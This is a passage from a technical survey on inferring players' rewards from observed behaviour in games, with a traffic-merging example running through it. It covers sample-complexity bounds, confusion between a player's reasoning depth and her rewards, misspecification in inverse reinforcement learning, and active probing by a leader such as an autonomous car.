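Finite data give only an estimate of the set of possible rewards. Researchers measure the error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either the true set or the estimate to the nearest point in the other. A small value means that every possible reward lies near the estimate and that the estimate includes no rewards far from the true set.

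For one-decision zero-sum games under QRE, Liao and colleagues prove that this distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, up to constants. If the rank condition holds, the true set contains one point, and the estimated payoffs converge to the true payoffs at the same rate. Otherwise, the estimated set converges to the true set, which contains many possible payoffs.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) finds the best possible rates for Nash equilibria in one-decision games, both zero-sum and general-sum. Each player has n actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the players repeatedly draw their actions from one fixed equilibrium. The analyst sees only the actions and wants an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

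If the players follow an exact Nash equilibrium, no finite number of observations is always enough to determine the feasible set of rewards. Suppose a merging driver has yielded in all 200 recorded encounters. If she never goes, yielding must be at least as good for her as going. But if she goes once in a thousand encounters, the two actions must be equally good, because a player in a Nash equilibrium mixes only between equally good actions. These two cases have very different feasible sets, but the recorded encounters can't reliably distinguish them, because a driver who goes once in a thousand encounters has an 82% chance of yielding 200 times in a row.

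The problem becomes solvable if the players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability p. The required number of observations then grows as:

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The first term accounts for identifying which actions the players use, and the second for estimating how often they use them. The formula omits constants and, for the matching algorithm, logarithmic factors, so it shows how the required sample size grows but can't be used to choose one.

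An approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than α by switching, avoids the sharp difference between never and almost never. The best rate for small ε is then:

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the required sample about ten times larger. To see why, suppose a player with two actions uses the worse one with probability p. That action can be at most α/p worse than the other, because otherwise she could gain more than α by dropping it. When p is small, a small error in estimating p greatly changes this limit.

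Rare actions also cause difficulties under QRE. In a Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows as:

|S| · |𝒜| · |ℬ| / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴]

Here |S| is the number of states, |𝒜| and |ℬ| are the numbers of actions, Δ is the smallest probability of any action, and ε limits how much a player could gain by leaving the strategies computed from the recovered rewards. If Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound rises by a factor of 10,000. It is an upper bound, so a better method might need far less data. The bound assumes the analyst can sample any state and any pair of actions on demand, which is impossible with recorded traffic.

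The difficulty arises in the merging game, even if the bound is pessimistic. In the equilibrium where the merging driver usually goes, the other driver goes only 0.3% of the time. If the analyst knows y and the other driver's exact probability of going, but estimates that the merging driver goes 97.96% of the time instead of the true 98.15%, the inferred value of x changes from −6 to about −40. Encounters in which the other driver almost always yields reveal very little about how much she minds a clash.

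Barbara and colleagues' algorithm counts how often each player takes each action, then returns every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. A set of linear inequalities defines these tables, so an analyst can later add constraints based on what they know about the game.

The same approach works with the QRE equation for the merging game. If other evidence shows that taking an open gap is worth between 2 and 6 more than waiting, the 43% equilibrium implies that going into a clash is between 3.3 and 8.7 worse than yielding. Sampling error would widen this range. More encounters from the same equilibrium could remove that extra width, but could not narrow the range further.

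## Telling rewards apart from reasoning depth, and the data that would do it

The equilibrium results in the previous section assume that each player correctly predicts what the other will do. A method that infers reasoning levels drops this assumption, so it has to learn the players' expectations from the same actions it uses to learn their rewards. Errors in the two estimates can then offset each other, so that together they fit the actions even though both are wrong.

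### Two explanations for one driver

In the merging game with the usual payoffs, each driver loses 6 in a clash. If λ = 1 and level-0 drivers choose at random, a level-2 merging driver goes 79% of the time, because she expects the other driver to go only 27% of the time.

A level-1 driver expects the other driver to go half the time. If a clash costs her c, going is worth this much more to her than yielding:

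0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 4 = 2 − c/2

When c is about 1.38, the level-1 driver faces a difference of 1.31, the same as the level-2 driver, and so also goes 79% of the time. The level-2 driver minds a clash more than four times as much, but no number of encounters of this kind would distinguish the two drivers.

If both drivers were certain that the other car was too close to stop, the level-2 driver would go 0.25% of the time and the level-1 driver about 20% of the time. An analyst who confuses the two would badly misjudge how dangerous a driver is.

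The inferred reward also depends on the level-0 rule. For a merging driver who goes 79% of the time, the next table shows the clash payoff an analyst would infer under each of the three rules from the earlier section on reasoning levels, assuming the analyst knows the merging driver's other payoffs and all of the other driver's payoffs.

| Level-0 rule | Clash payoff if she is at level 1 | Clash payoff if she is at level 2 |
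|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | −1.4 | −6 |
| Treat the other car as stationary | +1.3 | about −905 |
| Follow the other car's move | about −690 | +1.2 |

The two huge values arise because she is almost certain that the other driver will yield, so only an enormous fear of a clash could make her yield in 21% of encounters. An analyst would probably reject these values and the positive ones, which mean that she enjoys clashes. That would leave only the first rule, but the analyst would be relying on a view about what drivers want that did not come from the recordings.

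Tian and colleagues fix λ at 1 in their risk-sensitive model, which is harmless if all the payoffs can be rescaled together. In this example the other payoffs are known, so the scale is fixed and the choice of λ changes the inferred clash payoff. At λ = 2, going 79% of the time implies a clash payoff of −2.7 at level 1 or −24 at level 2. At λ = 0.5, the same rate implies +1.2 at level 1 or +0.3 at level 2.

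A whole merge contains many decisions in different situations, which makes the reasoning levels easier to tell apart. Tian and colleagues usually identified the levels correctly in their room-leaving simulations, but their fit used the same level-0 rule and λ as the simulated players. They note that a suitable level-0 rule may differ between applications, and nobody knows the right one for real drivers.

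### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this ambiguity goes when the analyst assumes nothing about how people reason. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including skill, biases and mistakes. In the merging game, a driver's level, her λ and the level-0 rule are all parts of her planner. The analyst observes behaviour π and looks for a planner p and a reward R that satisfy:

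p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, such as the one that produces π whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the behaviour completely, so observing more of it can't help identify the reward.

Suppose a driver always yields to cars that are too close to stop. Their argument allows at least three explanations besides the obvious one:

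- She wants nothing in particular and yields out of habit.
- She values yielding for its own sake and always does what she values most at that moment.
- She values not yielding, and always does what she values least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, an analyst who prefers simpler explanations can't rule out the three odd ones. They are among the simplest available, because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both a planner and a reward also adds very little to the program, so the explanation that a driver hates clashes and plans sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that the driver loves clashes and plans backwards.

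They also argue that a realistic explanation is more complex than the odd ones, since it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it applies. This part is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative evidence, such as the different explanations Americans and Indians gave for the same behaviour. The results about simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language. One could design a language in which the realistic explanation has the shortest program, but that would build the answer into the language.

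Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that preferences might be learnable from data once a few normative assumptions are made, meaning assumptions that people do not learn from observation. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share such assumptions.

The level-k model is a strong assumption of this kind. It allows only a few planners, and all those above level 0 pursue the driver's reward given what she expects the other player to do. That excludes drivers who act from habit or plan backwards. It leaves ambiguity about the driver's level, which observing drivers in suitable new situations can reduce. A poor fit would be evidence against the level-k model, but a good fit could not rule out every planner the model excludes.

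### When the assumed model is wrong

If an analyst must rely on assumptions, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for a single decision-maker with unlimited data. The person's true reward R* produces behaviour through one model, g, but the analyst assumes another, f. The analyst therefore infers a reward R′ for which:

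f(R′) = g(R*)

Skalse and Abate use two standards to judge whether R′ is still good enough. The weaker requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

By the weaker standard, the softmax model gives the right optimal policies if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often, even if the exact frequencies don't follow the softmax formula. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong λ, and maximum causal entropy, the model behind many later IRL methods, likewise tolerates only a wrong amount of noise. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors.

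None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition rule. The discount factor is a particular concern because analysts usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate note. Suppose a driver makes a decision every half second and is indifferent between a gain of 1 now and a larger gain three seconds later. The later gain must be worth about 1.9 to her if γ = 0.9, but about 1.06 if γ = 0.99.

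The result about transition rules applies to two-player games because the other driver is part of the merging driver's environment. If the analyst is wrong about what the merging driver expects the other driver to do, the analyst is using the wrong transition rule to explain the merging driver's choices.

For example, suppose both drivers are at level 2, so each goes 79% of the time. Yielding would be better for the merging driver, but she usually goes because she expects the other driver to give way. This violates the condition under which the softmax model is reliable. An analyst who assumes her expectations are correct would infer a clash payoff of about +0.6 and conclude that she mildly enjoys clashes.

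These theorems require the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expect the policies to be nearly right if the assumed transition rule is nearly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the reward. In the merging game, a small error in the model sometimes leads to a disproportionately large error in the reward. The clash payoff of −905 in the earlier table is inferred for a driver who thinks there is a 0.3% chance that the other driver will go. If she actually thought the chance was 1%, the same behaviour would imply a payoff of about −265.

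Skalse and Abate also consider restricting the rewards in advance, for instance to weighted sums of features. This hardly changes their positive results, but it can remove some negative ones. For example, if only one transition can earn any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Without such restrictions, none of the standard models of behaviour, even when correct, can guarantee the right optimal policies once the transition rule changes, as it does when a driver meets a new kind of opponent.

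### Changing what the other driver wants

The two drivers who each go 79% of the time are easy to tell apart if the payoffs change in a known way. Suppose each driver's payoff for going alone rises from 3 to 5, and both drivers and the analyst know this.

The level-1 driver still expects the other driver to go half the time, so she is more tempted to go and does so 91% of the time. The level-2 driver expects her level-1 opponent to be more tempted too, and to go half the time instead of 27%. Going and yielding are then equally good for her, so her probability of going falls to 50%.

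It matters whose payoff changes. The next table shows how often each driver goes when the extra 2 is available to one driver, to both or to neither.

| Who gets 5 for going alone | Level 2, clash payoff −6 | Level 1, clash payoff −1.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither driver | 79% | 79% |
| Merging driver only | 94% | 91% |
| Through-lane driver only | 27% | 79% |
| Both drivers | 50% | 91% |

The explanations are easiest to tell apart when the gap becomes more valuable only to the other driver, because any change in the merging driver's behaviour must then come from what she expects him to do. In five such encounters, the level-2 merging driver would take the gap once or twice on average, and the level-1 driver about four times. Making the gap more valuable only to the merging driver barely separates the explanations.

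This test assumes that something observable affects one player's payoffs but not the other's, which economists call an exclusion restriction. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a 2020 paper in which Aguirregabiria and Magesan used such a restriction to study players whose expectations may be wrong. They proved two results for games with many steps, and the merging game illustrates the logic of both.

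Let z be the through-lane driver's payoff for going alone, and let q(z) be the merging driver's estimate of the chance that he goes. As before, x and y are her gains from going instead of yielding when he goes and when he yields. If λ = 1, the logarithm of her odds of going is:

d(z) = q(z) · x + [1 − q(z)] · y

The exclusion restriction is that x and y do not depend on z. Suppose other evidence shows that she expects q = 0.27 when z = 3 and q = 0.5 when z = 5. She goes 79% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. This gives two equations, whose solution is x = −6 and y = 4. If she goes 10% of the time at a third value of z, the formula implies that she expects the other driver to go 62% of the time there. Similarly, Aguirregabiria and Magesan show that knowing a player's expectations at two values of the excluded variable is enough to determine both her payoffs and her expectations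 everywhere else.

Their other result is a test of whether players' expectations are correct, which does not require knowing any expectations in advance. With three values of z, subtracting the equations makes the payoffs cancel:

[d(z₃) − d(z₁)] / [d(z₂) − d(z₁)] = [q(z₃) − q(z₁)] / [q(z₂) − q(z₁)]

If the driver's expectations are correct, the two sides of the equation will agree, apart from sampling error, when the analyst computes the right-hand side from how often through-lane drivers actually go. If the sides differ by more than that, the driver is wrong about the other drivers in at least one of the three cases. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a driver who always expected half the true frequency would also pass this test.

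Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied their method to the number of restaurants that McDonald's and Burger King opened in the United Kingdom. They found significant evidence that Burger King's expectations were biased. When they assumed unbiased expectations, they substantially underestimated the effect of competition on profits. An analyst of merging traffic who makes the same assumption might also underestimate how much drivers mind a clash, as in several of the examples above.

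### Two kinds of variation, and how much of each

In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) ask how many different situations an analyst needs to identify the payoffs of one player who faces one or more rivals in a game with many states. They assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise in the player's choices, and that the player's payoffs are the same in every situation.

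Two things can change between situations. One is the transition rule, which determines how actions lead to new states. The other is the rival's strategy. Liu and Lin prove that these two kinds of change solve different problems:

- Under a single transition rule, potential-based shaping leaves the payoffs ambiguous however many rival strategies the analyst observes.
- With too few rival strategies, the player's choices reveal only averages over the rival's actions, however many transition rules the analyst observes.

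If the payoffs can take any values, the analyst needs at least two transition rules. With M states and B possible rival actions, the analyst also needs at least this many rival strategies, rounded up:

(MB − 1) / (M − 1)

When there are at least as many states as rival actions, this comes to B + 1. The smallest case has two states and two actions for each player, so the player has eight payoffs. Adding a constant to all of them makes no difference, which leaves seven numbers to learn. In Liu and Lin's example, three rival strategies under one transition rule determine six of these, and a second transition rule determines the seventh.

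Assumptions about the payoffs reduce these requirements. If the rival's action matters only through K features, K replaces B in the formula. When K is smaller than B, one transition rule can be enough. If a driver cares only about how many neighbouring cars go, not which ones, the analyst would need fewer rival strategies.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a useful estimate. If rivals enter a market 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time, those rates count as three different strategies, but an analyst would need a huge sample to learn anything from such small differences. Liu and Lin prove how quickly the information shrinks as strategies become more similar. With one rival, a tenth as much variation in strategies requires about 100 times as much data for the same precision. If a payoff depends jointly on what two rivals do, it takes about 10,000 times as much. A driver who minds going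 only when the cars ahead and behind both close the gap would have such a payoff.

Data on American Airlines and Southwest illustrate the problem. They comprise 2,204 quarterly observations of 241 US routes on which both airlines appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so its behaviour varied little. In three of the five groupings of the data, the variation between groups was no larger than sampling noise would produce. In the main analysis, the data determined 42 of 48 payoff dimensions in principle. Yet even for the best-measured contrast that depended on Southwest's behaviour, the uncertainty interval was 52.7 units wide, while the airlines' observed behaviour covered a range of 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

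Merging traffic may have the same problem. If through-lane drivers at one location almost always keep going, another month of recording will add encounters but little variation.

Liu and Lin's counts also assume that the player responds to the rival's actual strategy. Observing a merging driver in a place where through-lane drivers behave differently reveals nothing new if the merging driver doesn't know about the difference. For level-k drivers, the variation has to change what they expect other drivers to do.

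### Choosing the situations deliberately

An analyst who controls one of the players can create the variation. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a repeated leader-follower game. In each round, the leader commits to a strategy, which may be randomized, and the follower responds with a softmax choice. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the leader wants to learn the weights well enough to choose a good strategy.

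They first prove that watching a single pair of strategies is sometimes not enough. For any amount of noise, there is a game in which no algorithm that observes responses to only one fixed leader strategy can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level. This loss is what the leader gives up by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one. Neither unlimited data nor a different fixed strategy would remove this limit. The theorem shows only that such games exist, so a fixed strategy may be enough in other games.

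Suppose an autonomous car in the merging game commits to going with probability 0.5. A follower who wants to do the opposite of the car, with x = −6 and y = 4, goes 27% of the time. So does one who wants to do the same as the car, with x = 4 and y = −6. If the car then commits to going for certain, it earns about 3 against the first follower and about −5.8 against the second. No number of rounds at 0.5 would show which follower the car faces, but a few rounds at another probability would.

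Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses these probabilities systematically:

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader uses a planned mixture of strategies to get a rough estimate of the follower's weights.
2. The algorithm finds the weights that make all the responses so far most likely.
3. It picks the leader strategy whose response should tell it most about the weights that are still uncertain, observes the response and returns to step 2.

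The third step uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a response changes with the weights. Over K rounds after the warm-up, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

The warm-up could be a serious obstacle to guarantees about people because its required length grows exponentially with the follower's λ multiplied by the largest possible size of the weights. If this product rises from 2 to 4, the exponential factor grows from about 55 to about 3,000. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

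They tested the active algorithm in a simulated anti-poaching task, with a ranger patrol as leader and a poacher as follower. They compared it with patrols that chose strategies at random and with three methods that learned from a fixed equilibrium. That equilibrium was computed from the true rewards, which gave the three methods an advantage. Over 50 repetitions, with different numbers of poacher actions, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives. The simulated poachers followed the assumed softmax model, so the test does not show how well the method would work with real poachers.

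### Why a noisy follower can reveal more

The softmax assumption helps here because the frequency of each response shows how much better or worse it is than the others. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a leader who can see a softmax follower's exact choice probabilities needs only as many different strategies as it has actions to learn the follower's rewards. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number of observations it needs grows almost in proportion to its number of actions. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

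Wu and colleagues also give an example of what the perfectly rational model misses. The follower gets 0.9 from his first action and 1 from his second, whatever the leader does. The leader's payoffs are:

| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's first action** | 100 | 0.9 |
| **Leader's second action** | −99 | 1.1 |

A perfectly rational follower would never take its first action, so the leader should choose its own second action and earn 1.1. But experiments with people have suggested a λ of about 7.6 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. With that value, the follower would take its first action 32% of the time, and the leader would on average lose about 31 by choosing its second action and gain about 32 by choosing its first.

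More noise isn't always better, since a follower with λ = 0 reveals nothing. If λ is known, a single choice between two actions is most informative about the difference in their value when the follower picks the better one about 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues take λ as given. The noise must also be of the assumed kind, because a driver who often goes when she should yield may be careless or may have the wrong expectations.

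To learn the most about a follower, a leader may have to make a bad move. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, propose one method for gathering information alone and another for balancing it against the leader's own costs. They prove that the estimates approach the true parameters as the number of rounds grows. When the costs are quadratic, the leader's strategy also approaches the best one available. An autonomous car would need this kind of balance, because it can't drive aggressively at people just to learn how they react.

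In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, the leader has the easier task of identifying which of a few known types the follower belongs to. It picks the movements that make the two most similar types as easy to tell apart as possible. In simulations with wheeled robots, this identified the right type faster than random movements did. A possible use mentioned in the paper is an autopilot that meets an unfamiliar driver.

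All four studies assume that the analyst knows who leads and that the follower knows what the leader has committed to. Joint reward learning was meant to avoid assigning these roles. These assumptions are easier to justify in an experiment, where the analyst can make one car commit early and visibly, but the person in the other car still has to believe the commitment. Suppose an autonomous car is certain to go, but a driver with x = −6 and y = 4 thinks there is a 20% chance that it will yield. She would then go 1.8% of the time instead of 0.25%. An analyst who assumes she is certain the car will go would infer x = −4, so her expectations affect the estimate even when the car really is the leader.

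Probing also shows only how a person responds as a follower. To learn both drivers' rewards in ordinary traffic, the analyst would have to assume that people want the same things when neither driver has committed as they do when following.

### What traffic recordings and driving simulators could supply

Traffic recordings already contain some situations in which expectations hardly matter. When the through-lane car has stopped, or is too close to brake, every attentive driver should expect the same thing from it. Her choices in these two cases reveal y and x directly, up to λ. Serious conflicts are rare, so x would be hard to measure exactly, but it might not take many to rule out a low value. The level-1 driver with a clash payoff of −1.38 would go in about 20% of encounters with a car that can't stop, so the chance that she would yield in 20 such encounters in a row is about 1%.

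With rewards partly determined in this way, the analyst could use encounters in which the other driver has a real choice to ask what the merging driver expected him to do. The most useful comparisons would be between encounters that differ only in what the other driver wants. For example, he may be signalling to leave the road just after the merge, so keeping his place matters less to him. The merging driver must be able to see this difference, and it must not change her own payoffs. A lorry in the through lane would be a poor comparison with a car, because its driver may behave differently but a collision with it would also be worse for her.

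These comparisons work best when the same driver appears in several encounters. Cameras above a single merge rarely record the same driver repeatedly, but instruments inside a car can follow one driver for months. Without repeated observations, the analyst has to assume that the mix of drivers is the same in each kind of encounter, which could easily be wrong if, say, cautious drivers avoid the busiest merges.

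In a driving simulator, the researcher can program the other car to go with a chosen probability, tell participants that probability or let them learn it from practice, and then change it. Aguirregabiria and Magesan's result requires known expectations at two points, and this procedure supplies them. The researcher can also ask participants what they expect the other car to do, perhaps with a small payment for accurate forecasts, and compare their answers with the levels the algorithm infers. If the algorithm assigns a participant to level 2 but she says she expected the other car to go half the time, either the level or the level-0 rule is probably wrong.

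An experiment could test the levels themselves by having participants play for points and, in some rounds, raising the other car's points for going first while keeping the participants' own points the same. In the merging game, this change best separates the two explanations. Each condition should have few rounds, because participants will learn how the other car behaves and then base their expectations less on reasoning and more on experience.

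Losing points in a simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real crash, so simulators are better suited to measuring how people anticipate each other than how much they value safety. A researcher could estimate the level-0 rule and the mix of levels in a simulator, then hold them fixed while learning reward weights from recorded traffic. This would remove much of the confusion between level and reward if people anticipate other drivers on the road as they do in the simulator. As a partial check, the researcher could set aside recorded encounters in which the other car can't stop, and test whether weights learned from the remaining encounters predict how often drivers go in the ones set aside.
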